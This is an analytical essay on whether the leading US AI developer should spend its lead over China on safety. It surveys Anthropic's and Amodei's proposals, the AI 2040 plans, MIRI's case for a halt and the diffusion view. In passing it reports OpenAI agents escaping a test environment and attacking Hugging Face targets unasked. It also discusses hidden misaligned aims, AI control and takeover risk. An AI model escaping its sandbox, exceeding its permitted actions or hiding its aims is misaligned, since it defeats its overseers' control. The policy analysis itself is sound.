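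The case for pausing depends less on how much one fears a Chinese victory than the speeches suggest. Even if v is zero, as Bessent's words imply, a pause is better in the starting example as long as the chance that it loses the lead is below about 16%. A leader nine months ahead might well meet that condition if it stopped for one month.

A short pause may not fix much, which weakens the argument for pausing. If it only reduces the risk from 20% to 18%, it is worth taking only when the chance of losing the lead is below about 3%. Each month of pausing also leaves fewer months for the next emergency, which is probably the best defence of "every month counts". People can therefore favour continuing whether or not they accept the danger, but different evidence would change their minds. Stronger signs of misalignment should persuade those who doubt the danger, while those who already accept it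 need a reason to think that the leader would keep its lead after a pause or that the rival would stop too.

### Winning with a misaligned system

The main reply is that winning the race with a misaligned system gains a country nothing, because a catastrophe has the value 0 in the comparison whichever country built the system. If the leader knew that its system would escape human control, g would be 1 and continuing would be worth nothing, so even a small chance of a safe pause would be better. The race ending of *AI 2027* is an example of such a loss of control, in which a three-month American lead saves nobody. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, complained that companies are building such a system "without understanding what it wants". He wants the United States and China to slow down together.

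Among those who hold this view, Zuckerberg argues that market pressure will cause any company that neglects alignment to fall behind. That pressure should work for faults users can see, but it gives little protection against a system that behaves well with customers while hiding its aims, or one that does its damage inside the company before it goes on sale.

Trump's answer, as paraphrased by the Associated Press, is that winning would itself help address the risks. A leader with a secure lead could do more safety work than one with a close rival. But it must still control its AI system when it secures that lead, and OpenBrain fails to do so in the race ending.

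The most serious answer is that the rival's system may be misaligned too. If the pause in the example is certain to lose the lead, pausing is worth only 0.21, and going on is better until its risk of catastrophe reaches 79%. That result depends on assuming that the leader will certainly be overtaken and on placing a low value on a safe Chinese win. If the chance of losing the lead is 10% instead, the leader should stop once the risk of going on passes about 12%.

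## The view that a lead should be widened and then spent on safety

The further ahead a leader is, the less it risks by pausing. Some people therefore want to widen the lead while AI systems are still fairly safe, then use it to pause when the systems become dangerous. They share Sacks's and Bessent's worry about China, but they think the point of being ahead is to be able to slow down.

Aschenbrenner argued for widening the lead and using it for safety work in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expected the intelligence explosion to be short and to be the most dangerous part of the transition. He argued that a country only one or two months ahead would have to go through it at full speed, with no margin for trouble, while a lead of one or two years would let the country slow down at the worst moments, do more work on alignment,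 and still finish first. The three-month repair in *AI 2027* would take longer than a two-month lead allows, but would use only an eighth of a two-year lead.

Aschenbrenner thought American companies were wasting this margin by guarding their research so poorly that China could steal the important algorithms and later the weights. He therefore made better security one of his top priorities. He also hoped that a clear lead would make a deal possible, because China might accept limits in return for a share of the benefits once it saw that it could not win.

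### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to use policy to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon.

Most of the argument is about compute. According to one analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to another, tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. More compute also leads to better algorithms, because a company with more chips can run more experiments. Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as AI systems do more of the research, so a lead in chips should produce a growing lead in AI.

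Anthropic credits Chinese companies' talent, but thinks they stay only months behind by using two workarounds. They get American chips by smuggling them in or using data centres abroad, and they distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Using chips remotely is often legal, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not access to it from abroad. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

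In Anthropic's first scenario, the US government closes both routes. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says this gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI.

In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. Anthropic warns that in a race this close, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments might not dare to regulate them.

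A rough calculation shows how much the controls would have to slow Chinese companies. Suppose American companies are six months ahead now and progress steadily for two years. For the lead to grow to 12 months in that time, Chinese companies would have to progress at three-quarters of the American speed, and for it to grow to 24 months, at a quarter. If compute matters as much as Anthropic believes, a 12-month lead looks achievable. A 24-month lead would require the controls to work far better than they have so far.

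Anthropic wants the breathing room for rules and norms, though, and does not propose a pause or say how many months anyone should give up for safety. It also dislikes the word "race", because it expects a contest with no finish line. That is probably a sensible correction, but it makes the plan to widen a lead and then use it for safety harder to carry out. If the contest never ends, there is no obvious point at which the leader can use up its lead without risking its position.

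Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese companies that copy its models. Whether the argument about chips is right depends on the compute figures, not on that interest.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

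He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs the government's support.
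3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of models that can. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

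He doesn't want the United States to give up its lead to gain that time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his conditions that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and that these countries should restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and act against model theft and unauthorised distillation. In January he had said he thought the timing favoured this approach because China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period for AI to fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

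Amodei therefore wants to slow his own side through an agreement and the other side through a shortage of chips. The hypothetical example below shows how this could work over two years, starting with an American lead of six months. Each month of lead represents one month of progress at full speed.

| American companies | Chinese companies | American lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Full speed | 6 months |
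| Full speed | Half speed | 18 months |
| Half speed | Half speed | 6 months |
| Half speed | Full speed | 6 months behind |

If American companies advance at half speed for two years, they reach each level of capability up to a year later, which is the lower end of what Amodei asks for. If the chip controls also hold Chinese companies to half speed, the United States keeps its entire lead.

But the United States can use the delay that controls impose on China only once. It can widen its lead to 18 months, within the range Anthropic hoped for in May, or it can use the delay for the extra year Amodei asked for in September. It could do both only if Chinese companies made no progress for two years. Anyone who wants both a much larger lead and much slower progress at the frontier therefore has to say which comes first.

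*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed principles for a law to slow AI development. One is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Each waiting period would use up a small part of the lead.

The instalments may be too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a waiting period of this length beginning in January 2027. He assumed, generously in his view, that it would apply to every improvement in a model. In his model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, but they are far short of a year or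 two.

### A pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

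This is close to premise 5 of the argument for pressing on, applied to a company instead of a country. It is also more honest than an unconditional promise that the company would break under pressure. But Anthropic itself has to judge whether the lead is significant. DeepSeek's R1 showed that release dates can be a poor guide to what competitors have in-house, so a company that doesn't want to stop can always suspect that a rival is closer than it looks.

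In his November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, without making this conditional on a lead. But the promise applies only if the company loses confidence in the whole project. A leader with an ambiguous warning about one model, like the committee in *AI 2027*, would still believe that safe AI was possible.

A further problem with such a condition is that chip controls widen the American lead over China but not one American company's lead over another. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead of China and its best company is two months ahead of the next. That company can pause for only two months before it loses first place. The country could use more of the 18 months only if all its leading companies slowed down together.

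Amodei's plan therefore depends on its second step. Without an agreement among American companies, or a law that binds them all, a large national lead gives no single company much room to stop.

### Plan C

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, called a plan of this sort "Burn the Lead". Its *AI 2040*, written by Lifland, Kokotajlo and others and published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, an international deal that holds back superintelligence until 2040, and compares it with four alternatives. Timewell's summary describes Plan B as sabotaging China, Plan C as burning some of the lead on safety, Plan D as racing at full speed and Plan S as an indefinite halt.

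| Plan | What the United States does about its own AI | What happens to China's AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slows down under a deal | Slows down under the same deal |
| B | Goes as slowly as it can without losing to China | The United States works to slow it down |
| C | Pauses for a few months, then goes on | Carries on |
| D | Races | Carries on |
| S | Stops indefinitely | Stops too, if there is a deal |

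Plan C begins when the government can see that AI systems are about to take over AI research completely, which in this scenario happens by 2030. The government presses the leading company to pause for a few months during the intelligence explosion. Researchers use the time to work on alignment and on control, which means preventing a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. The company resists, and the struggle is largely political. China makes no verified deal, and the United States does not sabotage Chinese projects, so all the time for safety work has to come out of the existing lead.

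A leader has good reason to wait until then. The systems are close to the ones people worry about, so safety research on them is more likely to be relevant, and they can do much of it themselves. A rival with less compute may also need longer to catch up than the calendar lead suggests. But a leader that waits for the best moment may miss it, since at that stage a few weeks of delay in deciding could mean a much more capable system.

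Some critics think Plan C is better than Plan D but still a bad plan, for three reasons. A few months are probably too little time to make superintelligence safe. Even if the work succeeds, the superintelligence will obey whoever is in charge of it, which could be a very small group. They also think the plan carries too high a risk of a world war.

They appear to prefer Plan B to Plan C as well. In December, Lifland called for a pause as soon as possible and a serious attempt to negotiate a deal. He would fall back on Plan B only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless. Both plans use the lead to go slower, but Plan B also tries to extend the lead by slowing China down.

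This puts Amodei closer to Plan B than to Plan C. His version is much milder, with chip controls instead of sabotage, but it also combines holding China back with slowing down at home. The United States would follow Plan C if it had failed to widen its lead but decided to spend it anyway.

A low-ranked plan can still deserve most of the work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had already set out a similar series of plans, ordered by how much political will they need. He argued that people should mainly try to improve the outcome under Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. He and five others later wrote *AI 2040*, which argues for Plan A.

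### Does widening the lead provoke the rival?

China has not taken American talk of pacing as friendly. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The reaction is understandable, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps it short of chips, and China would be agreeing to remain second if it accepted both.

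Some worry that the export controls make China try harder. Anthropic replies that China was trying hard already. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls, and its chipmakers are still behind. Executives at Chinese AI companies also say a shortage of chips is a main limit on their progress. If they are right, more determination won't help China much in the next few years. But China could make better use of the chips it has, for instance by pooling them in one project, as it does in *AI 2027*.

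Theft, which is how China gets Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, is a more serious concern because China has more to gain from it as the lead widens. A stolen model that is two months ahead saves the thief about two months, while one that is two years ahead might save it two years.

Supporters of widening the lead reply that a small lead doesn't prevent theft either. By Anthropic's account, Chinese companies already smuggle chips and copy models on a large scale while they are only months behind. This is fair, but it means security has to improve as the lead grows. A lead built through two years of careful export policy could be lost in one night if someone copied the weights, so Aschenbrenner was right to treat security as part of the same plan.

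The worst response from a rival would be an attack. Scott Alexander's point about the rival that expects to come second is stronger if the leader is two years ahead, because the rival can no longer hope to catch up by ordinary means. The leader could say that it wants the extra time only for safety, but a genuine pause looks much like secret progress from outside, and the leader might use its lead for domination once the safety work was done. Embedded evaluators could confirm the slowdown, though China would have little reason to trust evaluators whom American companies had let in.

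Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead, because it then has more to bargain with. The race ending of *AI 2027* partly supports this. China offers a treaty as the American lead grows, but the US President refuses it.

### Would the leader spend it?

That refusal points to the weakest part of the plan. To win support for export controls and large investments, its advocates have to persuade people that losing to China would be a disaster, and those people will then be reluctant to give up any of the lead. Sacks's advice stayed the same as his estimate of the lead grew, and nothing suggests that an eighteen-month lead would change it.

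According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Kokotajlo said on a podcast that he had polled the audience at a talk he gave to about a hundred people, roughly 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked for a show of hands on how many months ahead of its competitors a company will be when it fully automates its own AI research, and how much of that lead it will voluntarily give up to go more slowly and safely. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead.

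That would be one month, and the repair in *AI 2027* takes three. A show of hands in one room is weak evidence, and people may answer differently when their colleagues are watching. The AI Futures Project is even more pessimistic. In *AI 2040*, it doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down on its own.

The audience's answer gives some support to building a larger lead. If leaders gave up a third of their lead, nine months would cover the repair, and Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would allow four to eight months of safety work. But nobody has tested whether real leaders would give up the same share of a larger lead. The share might well fall, because a leader that is far ahead can see victory coming, or it might rise, because each month matters less when the lead is long.

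Anthropic's own record is mixed. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. In November Anthropic promised to try out a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the intelligence explosion would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

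Lifland's model also covers a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of training an AI model, while other research continues. In his model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks that slightly underestimates the effect. A leader could therefore announce what sounded like a large sacrifice and still keep nearly all its lead.

Building up the lead also has a drawback. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz argues that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence it prompts others to race too. Suppose a company pushes harder and gains three months on its rivals, but this makes everyone reach dangerous systems six months sooner. Even if it then spends all three months on safety, there is less time for safety work than if it had never tried to pull ahead. Chip controls avoid this problem because they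 widen the lead by slowing the rival. People who want to widen the lead should therefore much prefer controls and better security to faster progress at home.

The best answer to doubts about whether a company would spend its lead on safety is to decide in advance. A company that waits for an alarming test result will decide under the greatest pressure, with competitors close behind and its staff divided. A law requiring a fixed waiting period would apply before anyone knew which company was ahead, and would bind its American competitors equally. Evaluators inside the company could report whether it complied. Amodei's proposals therefore fit together well, even if a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is too short.

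The waiting period is currently a 14-day experiment at one company. A law requiring it is unlikely to pass while Trump opposes strong regulation, and a government could still suspend that law when it became inconvenient.

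## The views that a few months' lead is too short or matters little

Sacks wants to keep the American lead and Amodei wants to use it, but both think it should determine how fast the United States develops AI. Two other groups disagree, for opposite reasons. The AI Futures Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that making superintelligence safe will take years, longer than any achievable lead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding think that a new technology changes the balance of power as it spreads through an economy, which takes decades, so a lead of a few months would matter little.

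### Why three months may not be enough

Kokotajlo co-wrote a story in which a three-month repair succeeds, but he doesn't expect real repairs to go that way. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he asks when anyone has ever solved such a deep problem in three months, and says this one will probably take more than a year. That is mostly an appeal to common sense, but he also gives three reasons.

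One reason a few months may be too short is that the worst failures may be hidden. OpenAI can learn from the Hugging Face attack because everybody could see that something had gone wrong. If a system knows it is misaligned and hides this until it no longer needs to, its developers won't know there is anything to correct. They would first have to find a way to detect hidden aims, and nobody can know in advance how long that would take.

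A few months' lead may also be too short because developers might have to stop more than once. Kokotajlo expects several changes of method on the way to superintelligence, with many training runs for each, and he thinks developers will sometimes have to go back and restart a run. Safety measures may also slow the ordinary work. He compares them to seat belts and airbags, which add to the price of every car.

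These delays add up. Suppose a developer could get from automated research to superintelligence in 12 months at full speed, but safety measures make the work take a third longer and the developer also stops three times for three months each. The developer would then take 25 months, a delay of 13 months. A six-month lead covers any one of the stops but less than half of the total delay. People who argue for pressing on usually consider a single repair, so if Kokotajlo is right, they underestimate the shortage of time.

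He makes the same complaint about Plan C, the plan to burn the lead. A government determined to beat China has to choose its rules to fit the lead instead of the danger. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how this goes wrong in the scenario. The leading company pauses grudgingly, its competitors catch up, and the pause ends when the companies tell the president that they can use 20% of their compute for safety and still move faster than China. According to the scenario, the safety teams in such a pause would be too small, too rushed, and too optimistic about their own work.

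Lifland has put numbers on the comparison, which Hamamoto reports. They assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% |
| C: burn the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| C with domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% |
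| A: international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Taken at face value, the figures don't show that months are worthless. Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds only about five weeks and raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. The next five years add 32 points. Some of the early gain presumably comes from the company taking safety more seriously rather than from the extra weeks. Still, a leader who could get only Plan C would have good reason to take it. Lifland objects that Plan C leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

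His co-authors disagree about that figure. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a takeover under Plan C at about 70%, and Greenblatt at about 20%. None of them puts it below 19% under Plan A. The estimates come from different parts of *AI 2040* and may rest on different assumptions. But if Greenblatt is right, several extra years would do little to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. He would need other reasons to prefer Plan A, such as the risks of world war and concentrated power.

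### Why about ten years

*AI 2040*'s lead author, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The figure is a compromise between how long alignment research might take and how long a deal might last, and nobody has calculated that alignment takes ten years.

In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down in 2029, let AI improve until it matches the best human experts in 2035, and then hold it at that level until 2040. Halting at today's level would be simpler, but Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough if they had a billion honest AI researchers that thought a hundred times faster than humans.

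The AIs doing this research must first be trustworthy. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A would begin by containing them and having independently trained AIs monitor one another. Humans would then use the time to make the systems honest before handing them most of the alignment research. Hamamoto reports that Lifland estimates Plan A would yield a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with about 200 under Plan D.

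In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why the plan doesn't call for a fifty-year delay. Agreements between rivals eventually end. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran "barely made it two years". Either side might also hide about 1.5% of its AI chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and a fifty-year delay might give it that time. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until someone could train a dangerous system on an ordinary university's computers. Alexander adds his own argument that each year of delay is another year in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen without the help that aligned AI might have given.

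Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure a decade would be enough, and Plan A allows the pause to continue if alignment remains unsolved. Overall, he expects that people will not solve alignment in time, because he doubts that they will adopt the plan or carry it out well.

The other authors are hardly more hopeful about adoption. The interview gives a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and Hamamoto, who reread the supplements in October, gives 3–15%. This is a serious weakness in the plan as advice, because a leader with a two-month lead and a suspect model can't make an agreement alone, and the claim that months are too few doesn't help it decide what to do if the rival refuses.

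The authors have since moved towards a slowdown that the United States could begin alone. Their tentative proposals for domestic regulation appeared in August in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The options Hamamoto lists include a temporary pause on improving frontier models, even those a company uses only internally, and a rule that only models at least nine months old may automate AI research. The authors still want China to join, but no longer insist that it join first.

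### The case for a longer halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for more than two decades, wants governments to build the means to stop frontier AI everywhere and then use them. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares made the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI system rather than design it, so nobody chooses its aims. Developers can correct a weak system, but a superintelligence would be able to prevent them from correcting it. They could therefore practice only on systems too weak to resist correction, and their method would have to work the first time they tried it on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't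 repair once it has left. Space agencies have lost many probes this way, although they understand rockets far better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network.

If that is right, how long alignment takes depends on the state of the science, and a few more months would only allow a few more attempts with methods that don't work. Two years would not help much more. MIRI therefore accepts that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead.

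People who favour a longer halt disagree with Plan A mainly about using AIs to do the alignment research. Plan A depends on systems that are capable enough to solve alignment but weak enough to contain. Those who want a longer halt suspect that no such systems exist, because an AI that could do the hardest parts of the research would be too dangerous to trust. Yudkowsky hopes instead that humans with enhanced intelligence could do the work, but even if the biology worked, children born with the enhancement would need about twenty years to become researchers.

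The AI Futures Project takes this position seriously, saying that its version of a long halt, Plan S, "might be better than Plan A". It says the choice depends on how hard alignment is and how long a deal with China would last. It prefers Plan A because it expects even a good halt to collapse within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have only old systems to study during the halt, so less safety work would be ready when the race resumed.

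### What happens if the agreement collapses

A slowdown could make the race worse. Computing power would keep growing under Plan A, and Kokotajlo concedes in 80,000 Hours that if the deal broke down after some years, both sides might restart with ten or even a hundred times the compute they had when they signed it. The postponed intelligence explosion would then go faster.

Plan A's answer is to make the progress reversible. Each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal, which should return both to roughly the compute they started with. Plan A also favours improving AI with more chips rather than better algorithms, because nobody can take back a leaked algorithm. The safety research would survive the deal's collapse, so humanity would enter the second race knowing more than it did in the first.

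Destroying data centres answers the worry about compute fairly well, if it works, but it does less to address the worry about losing the lead. Plan A makes AI research public and lets other companies and countries catch up. Alexander writes that the deal would suit China because China is losing and would get "an enforced tie". If the United States signed while six months ahead, it could be level with China when the race restarted. Destroying data centres wouldn't restore the lead, because China would keep what it had learned from the public research.

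Whether this is acceptable depends on premise 5, the claim that falling behind is worse for the leader than continuing with a suspect system. Anyone who thinks a rushed superintelligence is more likely than not to turn on its makers should readily accept it, but someone who puts that risk at 10% and the chance of a collapse at 50% probably shouldn't.

Some supporters of a longer halt would go further and dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that a country that broke the agreement would need ten to twenty years to rebuild them. But a hidden stock of chips would be much more valuable if nobody else had any.

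All of this assumes that superintelligence is close. Alexander admits in Astral Codex Ten that if AI leads only to some impressive inventions in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything". Narayanan and Kapoor expect an outcome closer to that.

### Power comes from use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its effects will arrive gradually, not that it is unimportant. They distinguish between new methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve very quickly while adoption takes decades.

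Electric factories are the standard example of slow adoption. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, laid out the building to suit the flow of work and trained people to run it differently. This took about forty years, and better dynamos wouldn't have shortened it much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in work such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators want evidence.

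They also separate intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. A clever system has little power until people connect it to something outside the laboratory. So a country whose best model is a few months ahead doesn't yet have a matching lead in power.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding uses historical evidence to argue that the most important technologies are general-purpose ones, which many industries use. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most from it, whether or not it invented it. This contrasts with many accounts of economic leadership, in which a country rises by dominating the newest industry and collecting the profits before others can copy it. A lead in AI would be very valuable if those accounts were right.

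He tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, which depended more on a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers than on a few brilliant scientists. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to pass the United States. It didn't, and Ding credits American firms' better use of computers across the whole economy.

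Three cases can't prove a theory, and these countries differed in more than their engineers. But the cases count against the assumption that whoever reaches the frontier first wins.

Ding has applied the idea to China and finds that the country is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. Others think China already leads in using AI in advanced manufacturing, and in Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, China makes up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Whichever country adopts AI faster, the gap in adoption could easily be larger than the gap in models.

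### What a pause would cost on this view

Suppose the United States has a new capability today and its economy needs 15 years to absorb it. China gets the capability six months later and needs 10 years, so it finishes four and a half years before the United States. If a pause had delayed the US capability by six months, the United States would finish five years behind instead. The pause makes a difference, but a much smaller one than the speed of adoption.

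The cost of pausing could be even lower, because companies would keep learning to use the models they already have. Kokotajlo, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about nearly everything in AI's future, thinks that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the world about as much as the internet did over 20 years.

The diffusion view reverses the usual ranking of which kind of restraint sets the leader back most. In a race to superintelligence, delaying a release sets the leader back little. But if power comes from use, a release delay sets the leader back much more than a halt to research inside the company, because it keeps the technology from everyone who might adopt it.

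Narayanan and Kapoor think little is at stake in a pause, but they don't support one because they think it would also achieve little. In their view, the dangers of AI depend mostly on where and how people use it, so more months in a laboratory wouldn't reveal them. They would rather strengthen the hospitals, banks and computer networks that AI acts on. They also doubt that a system would get control of anything important before it had proved reliable on less important tasks.

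They also object to what enforcing a pause would require. Keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands means closely supervising research and leaves the technology with a few companies or governments, whose failures would then affect everyone. All of these objections would apply to a twenty-year global halt, but few would apply to a voluntary two-month halt at one company.

Their reassurance about control is now less convincing in one respect. 80,000 Hours describes how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face first used previously unknown software flaws to break out of their test environment. If systems can take access that people have not given them, slow adoption is a weaker protection than it was for electricity.

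### Whether AI research could break the pattern

Steam engines and computers spread slowly because people had to reorganise their work around them, but an AI company that uses AI to do its own research only has to reorganise itself. It already has the data and the engineers, faces no regulatory barrier, and can usually tell within days whether an experiment worked. Kokotajlo complains in 80,000 Hours that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. In the Plan D timeline that Hamamoto sets out, AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives in early 2031, so a technology that takes forty years to spread through factories would be obsolete before most of them adopted it.

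The strongest objection to the diffusion view doesn't depend on disputing the history. Ding's evidence is about economic leadership over decades. It doesn't show what would happen if a single company made ten years of progress in one, or if its systems could do the reorganising that used to take humans so long.

The reply is that research also depends on the world outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI learns to do useful work partly by being used, so slow adoption holds back the methods as well as the products. For example, developers have to learn how a system fails in a real hospital before they can fix it, and that can mean waiting to see whether patients recover or relapse, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. The argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI research is somewhere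 in between, probably closer to programming.

Revenue gives some evidence about adoption. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and points out that OpenAI's revenue has been roughly tripling each year. At that rate it would reach the trillions by the early 2030s, which is faster than electricity spread. But sales can grow quickly while customers still use a product for a small part of their work, and extrapolating any threefold growth for long enough gives absurd results.

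Forecasts of economic growth divide people similarly. *AI 2040* has the American economy growing by about 50% in 2032, during what it describes as a slowdown. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, suspected that any supposedly realistic scenario with such growth is really "science fantasy". Someone who shares that suspicion has little reason to fear losing a three-month lead, or to give up a decade of AI progress to make superintelligence safe.

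In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen which showed that they disagree less than it seems. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger kind of general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that spreading today's AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad enough that governments should watch for one. They still disagree mainly about whether the much stronger system is coming soon. A government that accepts the diffusion view can treat a few months' lead as unimportant for now, but it would have to reconsider as soon as a company could automate its own research, and might have very little time to do so.

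## How large the lead is

If power comes from using AI, a lead of a few months hardly matters. Otherwise, it matters how long the lead is, and estimates differ. The fictional leader in *AI 2027* has a two-month lead when it must decide whether to stop, Scott Alexander assumed three months, and Sacks says six to nine. Published measurements disagree even more. In 2026, one well-known report said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", while another said it might reach nine months.

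Most of this disagreement comes from how and when people measured the gap. On broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were mostly four to eight months behind the best American ones.

### Measurements in months

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of that scale has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison covers models through December 2025.

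In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model nearly matched the best American ones in maths, but was closer to the older GPT-5 in software development, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had claimed the model roughly matched GPT-5.4, which was then seven weeks old. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, a gap of six months.

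Epoch's index scores V4 Pro at 149 and GPT-5 at 150, which supports the US government agency's assessment of V4 Pro despite The Decoder's fair concern that the agency may have a political agenda.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. The finding covers only cyber skills and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though NDTV presented it as a finding about Chinese AI in general.

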